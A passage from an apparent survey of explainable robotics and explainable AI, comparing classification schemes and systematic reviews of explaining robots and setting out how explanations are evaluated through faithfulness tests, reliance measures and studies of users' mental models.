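In the dishwasher example, the most useful explanation would mention that the robot cannot open the door while it is holding cups. The low rating for goals seems to contradict an earlier study by Kaptein and colleagues. Han and Norton report that adults in that study significantly preferred explanations that cited goals to ones that cited beliefs. One likely reason for the difference is that Wang and colleagues' participants already knew the goal from the scenario. Telling an employee who sent a parcel that the robot is delivering it would be useless, though a visitor who steps aside for the robot might find the same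 explanation helpful.

Wang and colleagues turned their results into two algorithms. The first determines when to explain, using a list of the actions a person expects after each action. If the next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list so that it does not explain the same sequence again. Each user can have a separate list. The second algorithm determines what to say by collecting the conditions that led to the current plan.

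The list is easy to build into a BDI robot, but it records actions without the reasons for them. Suppose the parcel robot once explained that it took the long corridor because of a crowd. If it takes that corridor again a week later because a door is locked, it says nothing, because the action is already on the list. The employee would probably assume there was another crowd.

Other researchers try to predict when a robot's actions will surprise people. Sado and colleagues describe a framework by Gervasio and colleagues in which the robot explains an action in advance if it differs from the robot's past behaviour or the agreed plan. Sakai and Nagai suggest treating explanation as one of the actions the robot can choose, so that it can learn to wait before explaining when a person is busy. The robot would then need to estimate the person's attention as well as their knowledge.

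### Three ways to classify the field

Sado and colleagues sort explanation methods by the type of agent. Deliberative agents have a model of the world and plan ahead, reactive agents respond directly to the current situation, and hybrid agents do both. Within these groups, they note whether a method depends on one application and whether it is transparent or post-hoc. The scheme helps someone who already has a robot and wants to know which methods might work with it, but it is often unclear where a method belongs. For example, Sado and colleagues list WHY-Plan under deliberative agents, although Korpan and Epstein implemented it on a hybrid controller. The hybrid group contains only one method, PeCoX, which explains a robot's perception separately from its goals and beliefs.

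Sakai and Nagai instead ask what a robot needs in order to explain itself, and name four requirements:

- a representation of its decisions that people can interpret
- an estimate of how the person thinks about the task
- a way to select the information that the person needs
- a way to present it

Sakai and Nagai checked 25 methods against this list. None met more than two requirements, and only four addressed how to estimate what the person is thinking. Sakai and Nagai chose the methods themselves, so these counts are weak evidence about the whole field. The list is still useful for finding gaps. For example, the BDI method can report a belief but cannot determine whether the employee already shares it.

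Milani and colleagues cover only reinforcement learning and classify methods by the part of the agent they explain. Feature-importance methods explain a single action by the current situation. A second group explains behaviour by the agent's training or by the parts of its task, such as its rewards. Policy-level methods describe long-term behaviour. The three schemes treat the same methods very differently:

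| Method | Sado and colleagues | Sakai and Nagai | Milani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | Reactive agent | Outside the four requirements | Training and task |
| Hayes and Shah's answers to questions | Reactive agent | Presentation | Feature importance |
| Rationales learned from Frogger players | Reactive agent | Presentation | Feature importance |
| Madumal and colleagues' causal models | Reactive agent | Selection of information | Training and task |

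Because Sado and colleagues put reinforcement learning without a world model under reactive agents, their main division does not distinguish between these methods. Milani and colleagues distinguish them better, but their categories do not cover model reconciliation or BDI explanations. Their feature-importance group also combines methods of very different reliability, such as a decision tree that controls the robot and a learned rationale that may have nothing to do with how the robot chose its action.

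Milani and colleagues considered policy-level explanation important but less studied than the other two groups. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later survey with the same main title, divides policy-level explanation into four approaches: readable task descriptions, visual analysis, interpretable policies and summaries. An interpretable policy can be either a surrogate or the policy the agent actually follows. The distinction between post-hoc explanations and readable models therefore also applies to robots, as does Rudin's objection to surrogates.

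## What systematic reviews of explainable agents and robots found

In *Explainable Agents and Robots*, Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019) set out to count which explanation methods researchers use most and how often they check that an explanation helps anyone. They believed theirs was the first literature review of explainable agency. Other teams have since reviewed overlapping parts of the literature under different rules, so comparing percentages across the reviews can be misleading.

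### Which papers the reviewers kept

Anjomshoae and colleagues searched four databases for combinations of words such as "explainable AI" and "robot", and found 303 papers. They kept 62, all from 2008 to 2018. Each paper had to make an original contribution, such as a model or a working system, which ruled out surveys. It also had to concern an agent or robot with goals, which included robots that learned by trial and error but excluded methods for explaining classifiers.

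Another rule, which matters more for the results, was that the agent had to explain itself through a deliberate act of communication, such as a sentence, a picture on a screen or a pattern of coloured lights. If the parcel robot takes the short corridor because the employee expects it to, it isn't deliberately communicating anything, so a paper about such a robot would not have qualified.

Two of the 62 papers date from 2009 and 18 from 2018, and almost half come from the last two years of the period. Robots that work alongside people accounted for 29% of the applications, robot navigation for 20% and games for 17%. The rest included a virtual firefighter for training crisis teams, a health assistant for children with diabetes, and programs that recommend films.

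In *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots*, Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera (2024) asked a narrower question about what methods exist for generating explanations in robots. Their search of five databases returned 803 results, which they reduced to 129 by limiting the date (2015 or later), language, subject and type of publication. They then added eight papers they had chosen in advance, removed duplicates, and screened the abstracts and then the full texts, which left 29. They scored each of these on a ten-question checklist and dropped seven, so the review covers 22 papers.

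The eight papers chosen in advance were also used to test the search, which had to find at least 70% of them and found six. These hand-picked papers have a lot of influence on such a small review, since six of the final 22 come from that list. The reviewers co-wrote two of those six. The checklist also removed Sakai and Nagai's survey of explainable robots, which scored 5 out of 10. Keeping it would have been odd, since the review's rules exclude surveys.

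Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, reviewed research on robots and virtual characters that interact with people. They began with 263 papers from 2009 to 2019 and kept 32. Two of the researchers judged every paper separately and discussed their disagreements. *A Literature Survey of How to Convey Transparency in Co-Located Human–Robot Interaction* (2023) covers robots in the same place as the user. Its search returned 1,126 results, and 71 papers remained after screening.

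Vocabulary made both searches difficult. "Transparent" can also describe a see-through material, or a remote-controlled arm that lets the operator feel what the robot touches. Nearly half of the papers that Wallkötter and colleagues excluded were on the wrong topic. But a narrower search would miss relevant papers, because only 36 of the 71 papers in *A Literature Survey of How to Convey Transparency in Co-Located Human–Robot Interaction* used the word "transparency" for the idea. Only 22 of the 71 defined the term they used.

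### What the systems explain, and on what basis

Of the 62 papers that Anjomshoae and colleagues examined, 39 used no theory from psychology or the social sciences about how people explain things. Folk psychology, which explains actions by beliefs and desires, was the most common among the others, at around 30%. The more general idea that people attribute mental states to others came second. Designers without a theory presumably relied on their own sense of what users would want to hear. That may work well enough, but it makes it hard to say why one explanation succeeded and another failed.

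The papers had no standard software either. In 22 of the 62 papers, the researchers did not name the platform or architecture behind the explanations, and in another 18 they built one for their own problem. That left 40 papers (65%) without a named architecture that another team could start from. Nine papers used a belief-desire-intention design, and the remaining 13 were spread over five other approaches, including neural networks and two kinds of Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choosing actions under uncertainty.

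Other reviewers found the same poor reporting. Wallkötter and colleagues wanted to compare the algorithms that decide what a robot should explain, but so few of the 32 papers they reviewed described one in enough detail that they had to draw on work outside the review. *A Literature Survey of How to Convey Transparency in Co-Located Human–Robot Interaction* attributes the lack of data for a meta-analysis to missing detail about how robots delivered their explanations.

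The reasons researchers gave for building explanations have changed since MYCIN, where explanation began partly as a debugging aid. Anjomshoae and colleagues counted 28 papers that aimed at transparency and 22 that aimed at trust, but only three that mentioned debugging and four that mentioned education. Teamwork and communicating the robot's intentions were also common motives, and a paper could have several.

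Anjomshoae and colleagues also sorted the explanations by content. In the largest group, with 26 papers, the explanations gave the reasoning behind a decision in order to improve the interaction. In another ten papers, they traced that reasoning in more detail, for example so that a user could find the source of a problem. In thirteen, they taught people a concept the agent had learned, and in nine they listed the operations it had carried out. Only four papers used justifications that did not necessarily follow the agent's actual reasoning, such as the remarks a neural network learned from Frogger players. These counts reflect how the explanations were designed, and the reviewers did not test whether any of them matched what the agent had computed.

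Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues used a simpler division. By the counts in their tables, the generated explanations are descriptive in nine of the 22 papers, causal in nine and contrastive in four. For the parcel robot, a descriptive explanation might be that it is taking the long corridor to the desk. A causal one would add that a crowd is blocking the short corridor, and a contrastive one would compare the two routes.

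Four contrastive systems out of 22 seems low, because 16 of the 22 wait for the user to ask something, and people who ask why usually have an alternative in mind. The employee, for example, wants to know why the robot took the long corridor instead of the short one. Wallkötter and colleagues point out that Tim Miller's review of the social-science research describes explanation in general as contrastive. But the labels may hide some of these cases, since a causal answer, such as that the short corridor was crowded, can also explain why the robot didn't take it.

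Half of the 22 systems explain in real time. Four of the others explain in advance, so that the user knows what to expect. The reviewers found that causal explanations generally come after the behaviour has ended, when the system can identify what started it.

Most of the explanations concern movement. Sixteen papers involve navigation, eight involve manipulating objects and eight involve decisions such as planning. Only three involve perception, and one involves conversation with people. These counts overlap because a paper can cover several skills. Researchers have therefore studied behaviour like the parcel robot's detour the most, and have done much less work on a robot that picks up the wrong parcel because its camera misread the label. Only one paper covers all five skills. It uses a language model to read the robot's logs, and is one of two papers that the reviewers co-wrote.

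*Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles* reviews 59 articles, chosen from 266 published between 2000 and April 2024. It concludes that explanations work better when they give the vehicle's reasoning than when they only describe its action. This agrees with the kitchen robot survey, in which people found a statement of the action almost useless. The review also recommends explaining before the vehicle acts, but leaves the best time to do so for further study.

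### How robots present explanations, and to whom

Text was the most common explanation format in the 2019 review by Anjomshoae and colleagues, at 47% of presentations. Visual displays made up 21%, logs and expressive movements 11% each, coloured lights 7% and speech 3%. Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues list text as the format in 14 of 22 papers, pictures in three, numbers in two and a combination in three.

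The figure for speech is probably low because many of the 62 papers in the 2019 review concern virtual agents, which already have a screen. *A Literature Survey of How to Convey Transparency in Co-Located Human–Robot Interaction* covers robots that share a room with the user, and 20 of its 71 papers used speech.

Other channels are rare. Six of those 71 papers used touch, including one with a soft sleeve around a robot's arm that inflates to show how certain the robot is. Neither that survey nor Wallkötter and colleagues found a paper in which a robot explained itself through beeps or other wordless sounds. This surprised Wallkötter and colleagues, who suspected that their search terms had missed some papers but also thought that beeps might be a poor way to explain anything.

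*A Literature Survey of How to Convey Transparency in Co-Located Human–Robot Interaction* found that in 31 of the 71 papers, researchers added something external to the robot, such as a monitor beside it. In one study, the experimenter told participants how the robot worked. Another 17 papers used abilities the robot already had, such as movement or gaze, and 13 built the explanation into the robot, for example with an added display. The survey concludes that transparency is usually an afterthought because most of these researchers do not design the robots they study.

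Only 14 of the 71 papers had robots combine channels, nearly always visual and audible ones, and Anjomshoae and colleagues described the approach as almost absent from their 62. This is not clearly a fault. *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles* recommends using several channels if they are distinct from one another, and otherwise only a visual explanation. Anjomshoae and colleagues favour more combinations but add that a simple signal, such as a light on a household robot, can convey a lot. If the parcel robot has already projected its route onto the floor, reading the same route aloud would mostly annoy people.

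In the 2019 review, 43% of papers had explanations that took account of only the situation, 10% had explanations that adapted only to the user, 6% did both and 41% did neither. About one paper in six therefore adapted explanations to the user, some to the user's age and others to personal preferences. The parcel robot would take account of the situation if it chose what to mention according to where it was and what was happening. It would adapt to the user if it gave a technician the estimated travel times and a visitor a short sentence about the crowd.

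Changing this did not seem to be a priority for researchers. Of the future challenges they named in the 62 papers, 29% concerned how to communicate explanations, 20% evaluation and only 8% personalisation.

### How often anyone tested the explanations

Anjomshoae and colleagues report that 59% of the papers they reviewed included a user study. Another 9% used only a computed measure that the researchers had devised for their own problem, and 32% had no evaluation. The reviewers were unimpressed by the user studies because many of them used relatively simple scenarios.

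They also graded each paper's quality. At least two reviewers graded every paper from their own knowledge of the field, and they averaged the results:

| Aspect of the paper | Good | Arguable | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Context and study design | 17 | 24 | 21 |
| Results and their analysis | 12 | 23 | 27 |
| Limitations | 9 | 30 | 23 |

Researchers were much better at saying why explanations matter than at reporting what theirs achieved. The reviewers graded the motivation as good in 40 papers and the results as good in only 12. They attribute the low grades for results to the papers without any evaluation, but this is not the whole reason. About 20 papers had no evaluation and 27 received a poor grade, so at least seven papers that did evaluate something reported it badly. The grades are the judgement of a few people and should not carry too much weight, but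 the difference between motivation and results is large.

In the later review by Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues, 11 of 22 papers proposed a way to evaluate explanations. The measures included users' opinions of how credible or brief an explanation was, response time and the number of words. Eighteen of the papers tested their systems only in simulation, three used a physical robot and one used both.

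Two of the review's tables together show that only one of the four papers with a physical robot also proposed a way to evaluate its explanations. That paper is Han and Yanco's 2023 study of a mobile robot that replays its past behaviour to explain what went wrong. The reviewers suggest that the pandemic may have pushed researchers towards simulation, since most of these papers appeared between 2020 and 2023. Space and hardware requirements are more lasting obstacles to using physical robots.

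Researchers measured whether people understood the robot in 24 of the 71 papers covered by *A Literature Survey of How to Convey Transparency in Co-Located Human–Robot Interaction*. Another 20 papers were surveys or design concepts without a user study, so the 24 are almost half of the 51 in which researchers could have measured it. Researchers were more often interested in trust, or in some other effect that understanding is supposed to have.

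For reinforcement learning, Wells and Bednarz's 2021 systematic review found no user testing in 17 of 25 papers (68%). The 2019 review measured something different, the share of papers without any evaluation, and its figure was less than half as high. A paper without user testing can still evaluate its explanations by computation.

| Review | Subject | Papers | What it counted or concluded about testing |
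|---|---|---|---|
| Anjomshoae and colleagues | Agents and robots that explain their behaviour, 2008–2018 | 62 | 59% had a user study, 32% had no evaluation |
| Wallkötter and colleagues | Robots and virtual characters, 2009–2019 | 32 | 18 measured trust, 14 robustness, 9 efficiency |
| Wells and Bednarz | Reinforcement learning | 25 | 17 had no user testing |
| *A Literature Survey of How to Convey Transparency in Co-Located Human–Robot Interaction* | Robots in the same place as the user | 71 | 24 measured understanding |
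| Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues | Methods for generating robots' explanations, from 2015 | 22 | 11 proposed a way to evaluate explanations |
| *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles* | Automated vehicles, 2000–2024 | 59 | More validation in the real world needed |

### Why 59% and 50% do not show a trend

Anjomshoae and colleagues found in 2019 that 59% of papers included user studies, while Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues found in 2024 that 50% proposed a method for evaluating explanations, with or without people. Because these figures measure different things, the lower one doesn't show that testing has declined.

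The closest figure in the 2019 review, the 68% of papers with any evaluation, isn't comparable either, though using it would make the apparent decline look even steeper. Researchers can run an experiment with an explaining robot without proposing a way to judge its explanations, and the later review's checklist has separate questions for the two.

The checklist also affected which papers the reviewers kept, all of which scored at least 7.5 out of ten. It gives one point for a yes and half a point for a partial yes. A paper with no experiment and no evaluation of its explanations loses two points, and would probably lose two more on the questions about relevant data and rigorous analysis, leaving it with six at most.

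The 50% therefore describes only papers that had passed a test that favored papers with evaluations. The review doesn't report how many of the seven rejected papers evaluated their explanations. If none did, the share among all 29 was 38%, and if all did, it was 62%. Rejecting these seven papers late in the selection could have changed the figure by about 12 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the difference between the two reviews.

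Both reviews cover the years 2015 to 2018, but they selected very different numbers of papers from that period. Anjomshoae and colleagues kept 42, while Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues kept one, by Gong and Zhang, on a robot that signals its intentions to human teammates. Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues also considered a 2018 paper by Borgo and colleagues on explaining the decisions of planning software, which is among the 62 in the earlier review, but they dropped it because it scored 3.5 on the checklist. Some of the difference is deliberate, because the later review leaves out virtual agents. Still, the difference is so large that the two reviews' percentages can hardly describe the same field.

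The small number of papers is also a problem. If the 22 papers were a random sample from a larger literature, a count of 11 would be compatible with a true share between about 28% and 72%. Anjomshoae and colleagues could have used a single set of rules to compare early and late papers from the decade they reviewed, but they report evaluation only for the whole period.

### Did the explanations help?

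Most of these reviewers counted what researchers did. Wallkötter and colleagues also recorded what the researchers found, using three kinds of outcome. Trust is how willing people are to accept the robot's decisions or how confident they are about its workings, according to their own ratings. Robustness is how well the person and robot avoid failures, and efficiency is how quickly they finish. By the entries in the review's table, the papers divide as follows:

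| Outcome | Improved | No significant difference | Got worse | No statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Robustness | 10 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Efficiency | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The result for robustness is the most convincing, because most of these studies counted something observable, such as how often people reached a goal. The usual explanation is that people who understand a robot can anticipate where it will perform badly. The trust result is weaker than it appears, because eight of the 18 papers had no statistical test and the researchers often wrote their own questionnaires. Higher trust is also an improvement only if the robot is trustworthy.

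The evidence on efficiency is mixed. Wallkötter and colleagues suggest that explanations prevent some mistakes but take time to give and understand, so the two effects cancel out. This is plausible, but none of the reviewed studies tested it directly.

Readers should be cautious about the column of zeros, because researchers who find that their explanations made things worse may be less likely to publish, and counting significant results ignores how large the effects were. Some explanations are harmful or useless. *A Literature Survey of How to Convey Transparency in Co-Located Human–Robot Interaction* mentions a study by Kim and Hinds in which participants understood less when a robot explained itself. Bauer and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Yuan and colleagues as evidence that a robot's explanations may fail to improve people's understanding or decisions.

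The table also doesn't show which kind of explanation to use. Few researchers had compared one social cue with another, and those who did often found no significant difference. A designer can infer that some explanation is probably better than none, but not whether the parcel robot should speak or display a message.

### Which gaps recur

The reviewers agree most clearly that the field lacks shared measures. Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues found no standard way to evaluate a robot's explanations. Wallkötter and colleagues found that even "accuracy" had different meanings. In one paper it meant how well a robot performed after a person had taught it, and in another it meant how well people thought they could predict the robot's moves. Bauer and colleagues discuss studies of robots that reason about people's mental states. They report that none of these studies used criteria specific to explainable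 AI, although some of the researchers described their work as explainable AI.

Some researchers measure understanding by checking whether a person's picture of the robot is correct, and others by asking whether the person feels they understand it. *Dynamics of mental models* (2025) examines this distinction with a robot outside the laboratory. *A Literature Survey of How to Convey Transparency in Co-Located Human–Robot Interaction* found mostly the second kind of measure, typically questions that began "I understand". *Measuring User Understanding in Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, by Gebelli, Pramanick and colleagues (2025), is a systematic review devoted to the subject.

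Several reviews found few studies in realistic settings, though each review counted something different. Simulation dominated the 22 papers on generating explanations, and simple scenarios were common in the 62 papers from the 2019 review. Wallkötter and colleagues list ten papers in which people only watched a robot or looked at its plans, and eight in which they worked with a robot or another AI system. They consider tests in which people work with the system the gold standard, because a person with a task cannot give the explanation full attention. For example, an employee may understand the parcel robot's message when watching a video but miss it while carrying coffee down the corridor.

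Few papers combined channels in the reviews that counted them, three of 22 in one and 14 of 71 in another. These counts are well supported, but the reviews contain little evidence that combining channels more often would help.

The evidence on personalisation is weaker than its frequent mention suggests, because the percentages come from Anjomshoae and colleagues alone. Two other reviews support them indirectly. Wallkötter and colleagues list how a robot could keep track of what a person expects and believes as an open question, and Sakai and Nagai found a shortage of methods for estimating what the user is thinking. A newer review could usefully repeat the count, because a language model can reword an explanation for a different reader far more easily than the fixed templates of the 2010s could. The robot would still have to find out what the person already knows, which is harder than rewording.

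Some findings come from only one review. Only Anjomshoae and colleagues counted how many papers used a theory of explanation, and only Wallkötter and colleagues tabulated the effects on efficiency. The advice to explain before acting comes from the review of automated vehicles. Passengers in those vehicles may have only seconds to react, so the advice may not suit other settings, such as a robot in a kitchen.

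Anjomshoae and colleagues report that very few of their papers addressed agents that explain themselves to other agents, though they give no number. This finding also comes from a single review. Their selection rules did not cause the scarcity, since they searched for "explainable multi-agent systems" and accepted explanations addressed to another agent. Other reviewers could not confirm the finding, because Wallkötter and colleagues searched only for papers that involved people, and *A Literature Survey of How to Convey Transparency in Co-Located Human–Robot Interaction* excludes communication between robots.

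## What it means to evaluate an explanation

An evaluation of an explanation can measure at least six things. Researchers often call an explanation good after measuring only one of them, but an explanation that does well on one can do badly on another.

### Six properties that are easy to confuse

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the system actually produced its output, and plausibility is the degree to which it convinces people. If the bank's model refuses an applicant because of a postcode and the explanation gives missed payments as the reason, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. LIME's explanation that a classifier relied on the word "Posting" was faithful, but people asked to rate how sensible it sounded would probably have given it a low score.

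Satisfaction is a person's opinion of an explanation, for example whether it seems clear and detailed enough. Understanding is what the person has learned about the system. A person's belief that they understand the system is also an opinion, and it may be wrong.

Task performance is how well people do their work with the system, usually measured by accuracy or speed. Appropriate reliance means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice.

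Researchers can test faithfulness without any participants, but the other five properties depend on people. An explanation can increase trust without being faithful. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when they received misleading explanations than when they received truthful ones that revealed the bias.

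### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, classify evaluations by who takes part and what they do:

| Level | Participants | Task | Example from the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | None | A formal measure replaces human judgement | Counting the rules in a rule list |
| Human-grounded | Lay people | Simplified | Volunteers predict the model's verdict on invented applications |
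| Application-grounded | Intended users, often experts | Real | Loan officers decide applications with the explanations in front of them |

Functionally grounded tests are inexpensive, but they are informative only if the formal measure corresponds to something people need. A shorter rule list, for example, is progress only if people understand shorter lists better. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend these tests mainly after experiments with people have validated the measure. They also accept such tests for early-stage methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

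Human-grounded tests let researchers recruit more people for less money and control conditions such as time pressure. Application-grounded tests are the most expensive and give the most direct evidence. For these, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the system's explanations with those people wrote to help others do the same task. This is a demanding standard because a loan officer, for example, may learn a lot from a colleague's notes.

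"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" proposes a large table to find out when a simpler test can replace an experiment in a real application. The table would have real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. Patterns in it might show which features of a task matter, such as how long the user has to read the explanation. That time can range from seconds for a doctor at a bedside to days for a scientist studying a data set. Filling in the table would take a lot of work because every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

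Some studies don't clearly belong to one level. Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples of application-grounded tests involve experts, but a refused loan applicant is an intended user without being an expert. Buçinca and colleagues count tests with any intended users as application-grounded. Real users may also face an artificial task, as when loan officers judge old applications for an experiment and know that their answers won't affect anyone.

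*An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) sorts studies by purpose. In its sample, 69% examined a general idea about explanation, 24% examined evaluation methods and only 7% examined a particular application. The studies of general ideas were often well designed but relied on fictional or simplified tasks, so their results may not apply to people at work.

### Testing faithfulness by deletion

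Faithfulness is easiest to test when researchers know how the model works. For example, they can apply an explanation method to a logistic regression and check whether the method finds the features with the most influence. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, lists such comparisons among the common ways to test faithfulness. These comparisons can reveal a bad method, but a method that passes may still fail on a neural network.

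For a neural network, there is usually no list of true contributions to compare with. A deletion test gets around this by removing the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest. If the model relied on those parts, its output should change quickly. For a heat map that explains why a network labelled a photograph "cat", the test works as follows:

1. Run the network on the photograph and record its score for "cat".
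2. Divide the photograph into 100 squares and rank them by their importance on the heat map.
3. Grey out the ten highest-ranked squares, run the network again and record the new score.
4. Grey out the next ten and repeat.
5. Do the same with the squares in random order, for comparison.

With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Squares greyed out | "Cat" score, heat map's order | "Cat" score, random order |
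|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

Over the three rounds of deletion, the score averages 0.30 when squares are deleted in the heat map's order and 0.76 when they are deleted in random order. The heat map therefore seems to highlight squares that influence the network's output.

The main weakness of the test is that a photograph with thirty grey squares may be unlike anything in the network's training data. The score could fall because the image is unusual rather than because the squares hide the cat. The random order controls for this only partly, because the heat map's squares tend to form one large patch while random squares are scattered, and the two patterns may distort the score to different degrees.

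Researchers can retrain the network on photographs with grey squares so that it learns to handle them, but they are then testing a different network from the one they wanted to explain. They can also fill the gaps with realistic scenery, in which case the result depends partly on the software that generates the scenery.

Deleting a feature is no easier with tables of records. Setting an applicant's debts to zero makes the record describe someone without debts, not someone whose debts are unknown. Using the average debt instead may create an applicant who could not exist. The choice of replacement value affects the result, as it does with Shapley values.

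A deletion test can also mislead when two features carry the same information. If the bank records both monthly and annual salary, deleting either one may change nothing because the model can use the other. A test that deletes one feature at a time would then make salary look unimportant. The test also favours methods that themselves rely on deletion, such as LIME, so a good result may partly reflect assumptions that the method and the test share.

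### Testing what people understand and think

In a forward prediction test, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, people receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. For example, volunteers could study explanations of twenty past decisions by the bank's model and then predict its decisions on twenty new applications.

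When a test asks volunteers to predict a model's decisions, the explanations must not reveal those decisions. A volunteer who reads "refused because of high debts" can report the refusal without understanding anything about the model. The test also needs a comparison group that sees the same cases without explanations, because volunteers can score well without them. If the model approves 70% of applicants, a volunteer who always predicts approval will score about 70%.

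In a harder version, counterfactual simulation, people say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe a forced choice, in which people see two explanations and pick the one they think is better. This measures preference, and people may prefer the less faithful explanation.

On satisfaction scales, people rate how much they agree with statements, often from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. A scale is validated if researchers have checked that it measures what it is supposed to. In *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) recommend Hoffman and colleagues' Explanation Satisfaction Scale and say it is the only validated scale they know of for satisfaction with AI explanations. Even on a validated scale, a high rating doesn't show that the explanation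 is true or that the person understood it.

### Measuring reliance

Suppose people decide 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and a system recommends the right answer in 80 of them. Without explanations, people follow 70 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones. With explanations, they follow 78 right ones and 18 wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 80% | 96% |
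| Correct decisions | 80% | 80% |
| Overreliance (wrong recommendations followed) | 10 of 20, or 50% | 18 of 20, or 90% |
| Underreliance (right recommendations rejected) | 10 of 80, or 12.5% | 2 of 80, or 2.5% |

Because there are only two answers, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation gives the right answer. People therefore make 80 correct decisions without explanations (70 + 10) and 80 with them (78 + 2).

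People with explanations caught only two of the system's 20 errors, compared with ten before. They also rejected fewer correct recommendations, which exactly offset the loss, so their overall accuracy did not change. A researcher who measured only accuracy would therefore report no effect, while one who measured only agreement might report that the explanations had increased trust.

The two effects cancel only because the system is right in 80% of cases. If *p* is the share of cases in which the system is right, *r* the share of right recommendations that people follow and *w* the share of wrong ones, their accuracy is

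$$A=p\,r+(1-p)(1-w)$$

With explanations, *r* rises from 0.875 to 0.975 and *w* from 0.50 to 0.90. If these rates stayed the same and the system were right in 90% of cases, explanations would raise accuracy from about 84% to 89%. If it were right in only 60% of cases, they would lower accuracy from 72.5% to 62.5%. An experiment with an unusually accurate system can therefore make explanations look more helpful than they would be in practice.

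Agreement is also an imperfect measure of reliance, because a person who agrees with a recommendation may have reached the same answer independently. Researchers can ask for an answer first, then show the recommendation and record who changes their mind. But answering first may affect how much people rely on the system. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the recommendation.

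### Evidence that the measures disagree

#### Predicting the AI and deciding for oneself

Buçinca and colleagues ran two online experiments to test whether a simplified task gives the same results as actual decisions. Both used photographs of 24 plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was designed to be wrong a quarter of the time.

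In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content of each plate and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 received recommendations with explanations, 19 received recommendations alone and 18 had no help.

The experiments compared two kinds of explanation. One showed four plates that the AI rated as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Each person who received explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session.

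| | Predicting the AI's decision | Deciding for oneself |
|---|---|---|
| More trusted explanation | Similar plates (58% of people) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Preferred explanation | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Correct answers with similar plates when the AI erred | 40% | 63% |
| Correct answers with ingredients when the AI erred | 41% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. In the second experiment, they preferred the explanation that made them worse at noticing the AI's errors. Each question had only two answers, so the last two figures in the right-hand column mean that people followed 37% of wrong recommendations when shown similar plates and 52% when shown ingredients. When the AI was right, people were about equally accurate with either explanation.

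A researcher relying on the prediction task would have found no difference in performance between the explanations. Participants in that task preferred the explanation that later proved better at exposing errors, but the researcher would have had no way of knowing that it was better.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from mental effort. People who have to predict the AI's decision must study its explanations, and they rated the ingredients as more demanding. People who make their own decisions can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. This is plausible, but the experiments did not measure how closely people read the explanations. When 11 other people thought aloud while making their own decisions, eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention, but the sample is too small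 to settle the question.

The team repeated both experiments with almost identical designs and got the same main results. But the experiments used one kind of task and a simulated AI, so the results show that these measures can disagree but not how often they do.

#### Feeling that one understands a robot

The second piece of evidence comes from *Dynamics of mental models*, which followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants in a rehabilitation unit where a robot patrolled patients' rooms for five weeks. The robot sent an alert to the staff's phones if it found someone on the floor, a patient standing alone or a closed door that should have been open.

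The staff completed 105 questionnaires. Each had six multiple-choice questions about the robot, such as what it would do after a closed-door alarm, and the share of correct answers measured actual understanding. After each question, the staff rated their own understanding of the topic from 1 to 7, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers separated topics that people had had a chance to learn about from topics on which they had received no information. Nineteen people answered the questions immediately before and after an introductory tutorial:

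| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding, topics covered | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Actual understanding, topics covered | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Perceived understanding, topics not covered | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Actual understanding, topics not covered | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The tutorial improved both perceived and actual understanding of the topics it covered. People also felt they understood the other topics much better, although the small rise in their scores on those topics was not statistically significant. Random guessing among the five options per question would give a score of about 0.20, so they probably knew little about those topics before or after the tutorial.

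Using the robot had a similar effect. The more hours people spent logged in to its app, the higher they rated their understanding, even of topics they had no information about (a correlation of 0.30). On those topics, their actual scores fell with more use (−0.40). The researchers think people had formed intuitive but wrong ideas about the robot that nothing corrected.

The correlations are less certain than they would be with 67 separate participants, because many of the 67 questionnaires were filled in by the same people. Logged-in time is also a rough measure of use. When the researchers compared people by weeks worked alongside the robot, the differences were in much the same direction but were not significant.

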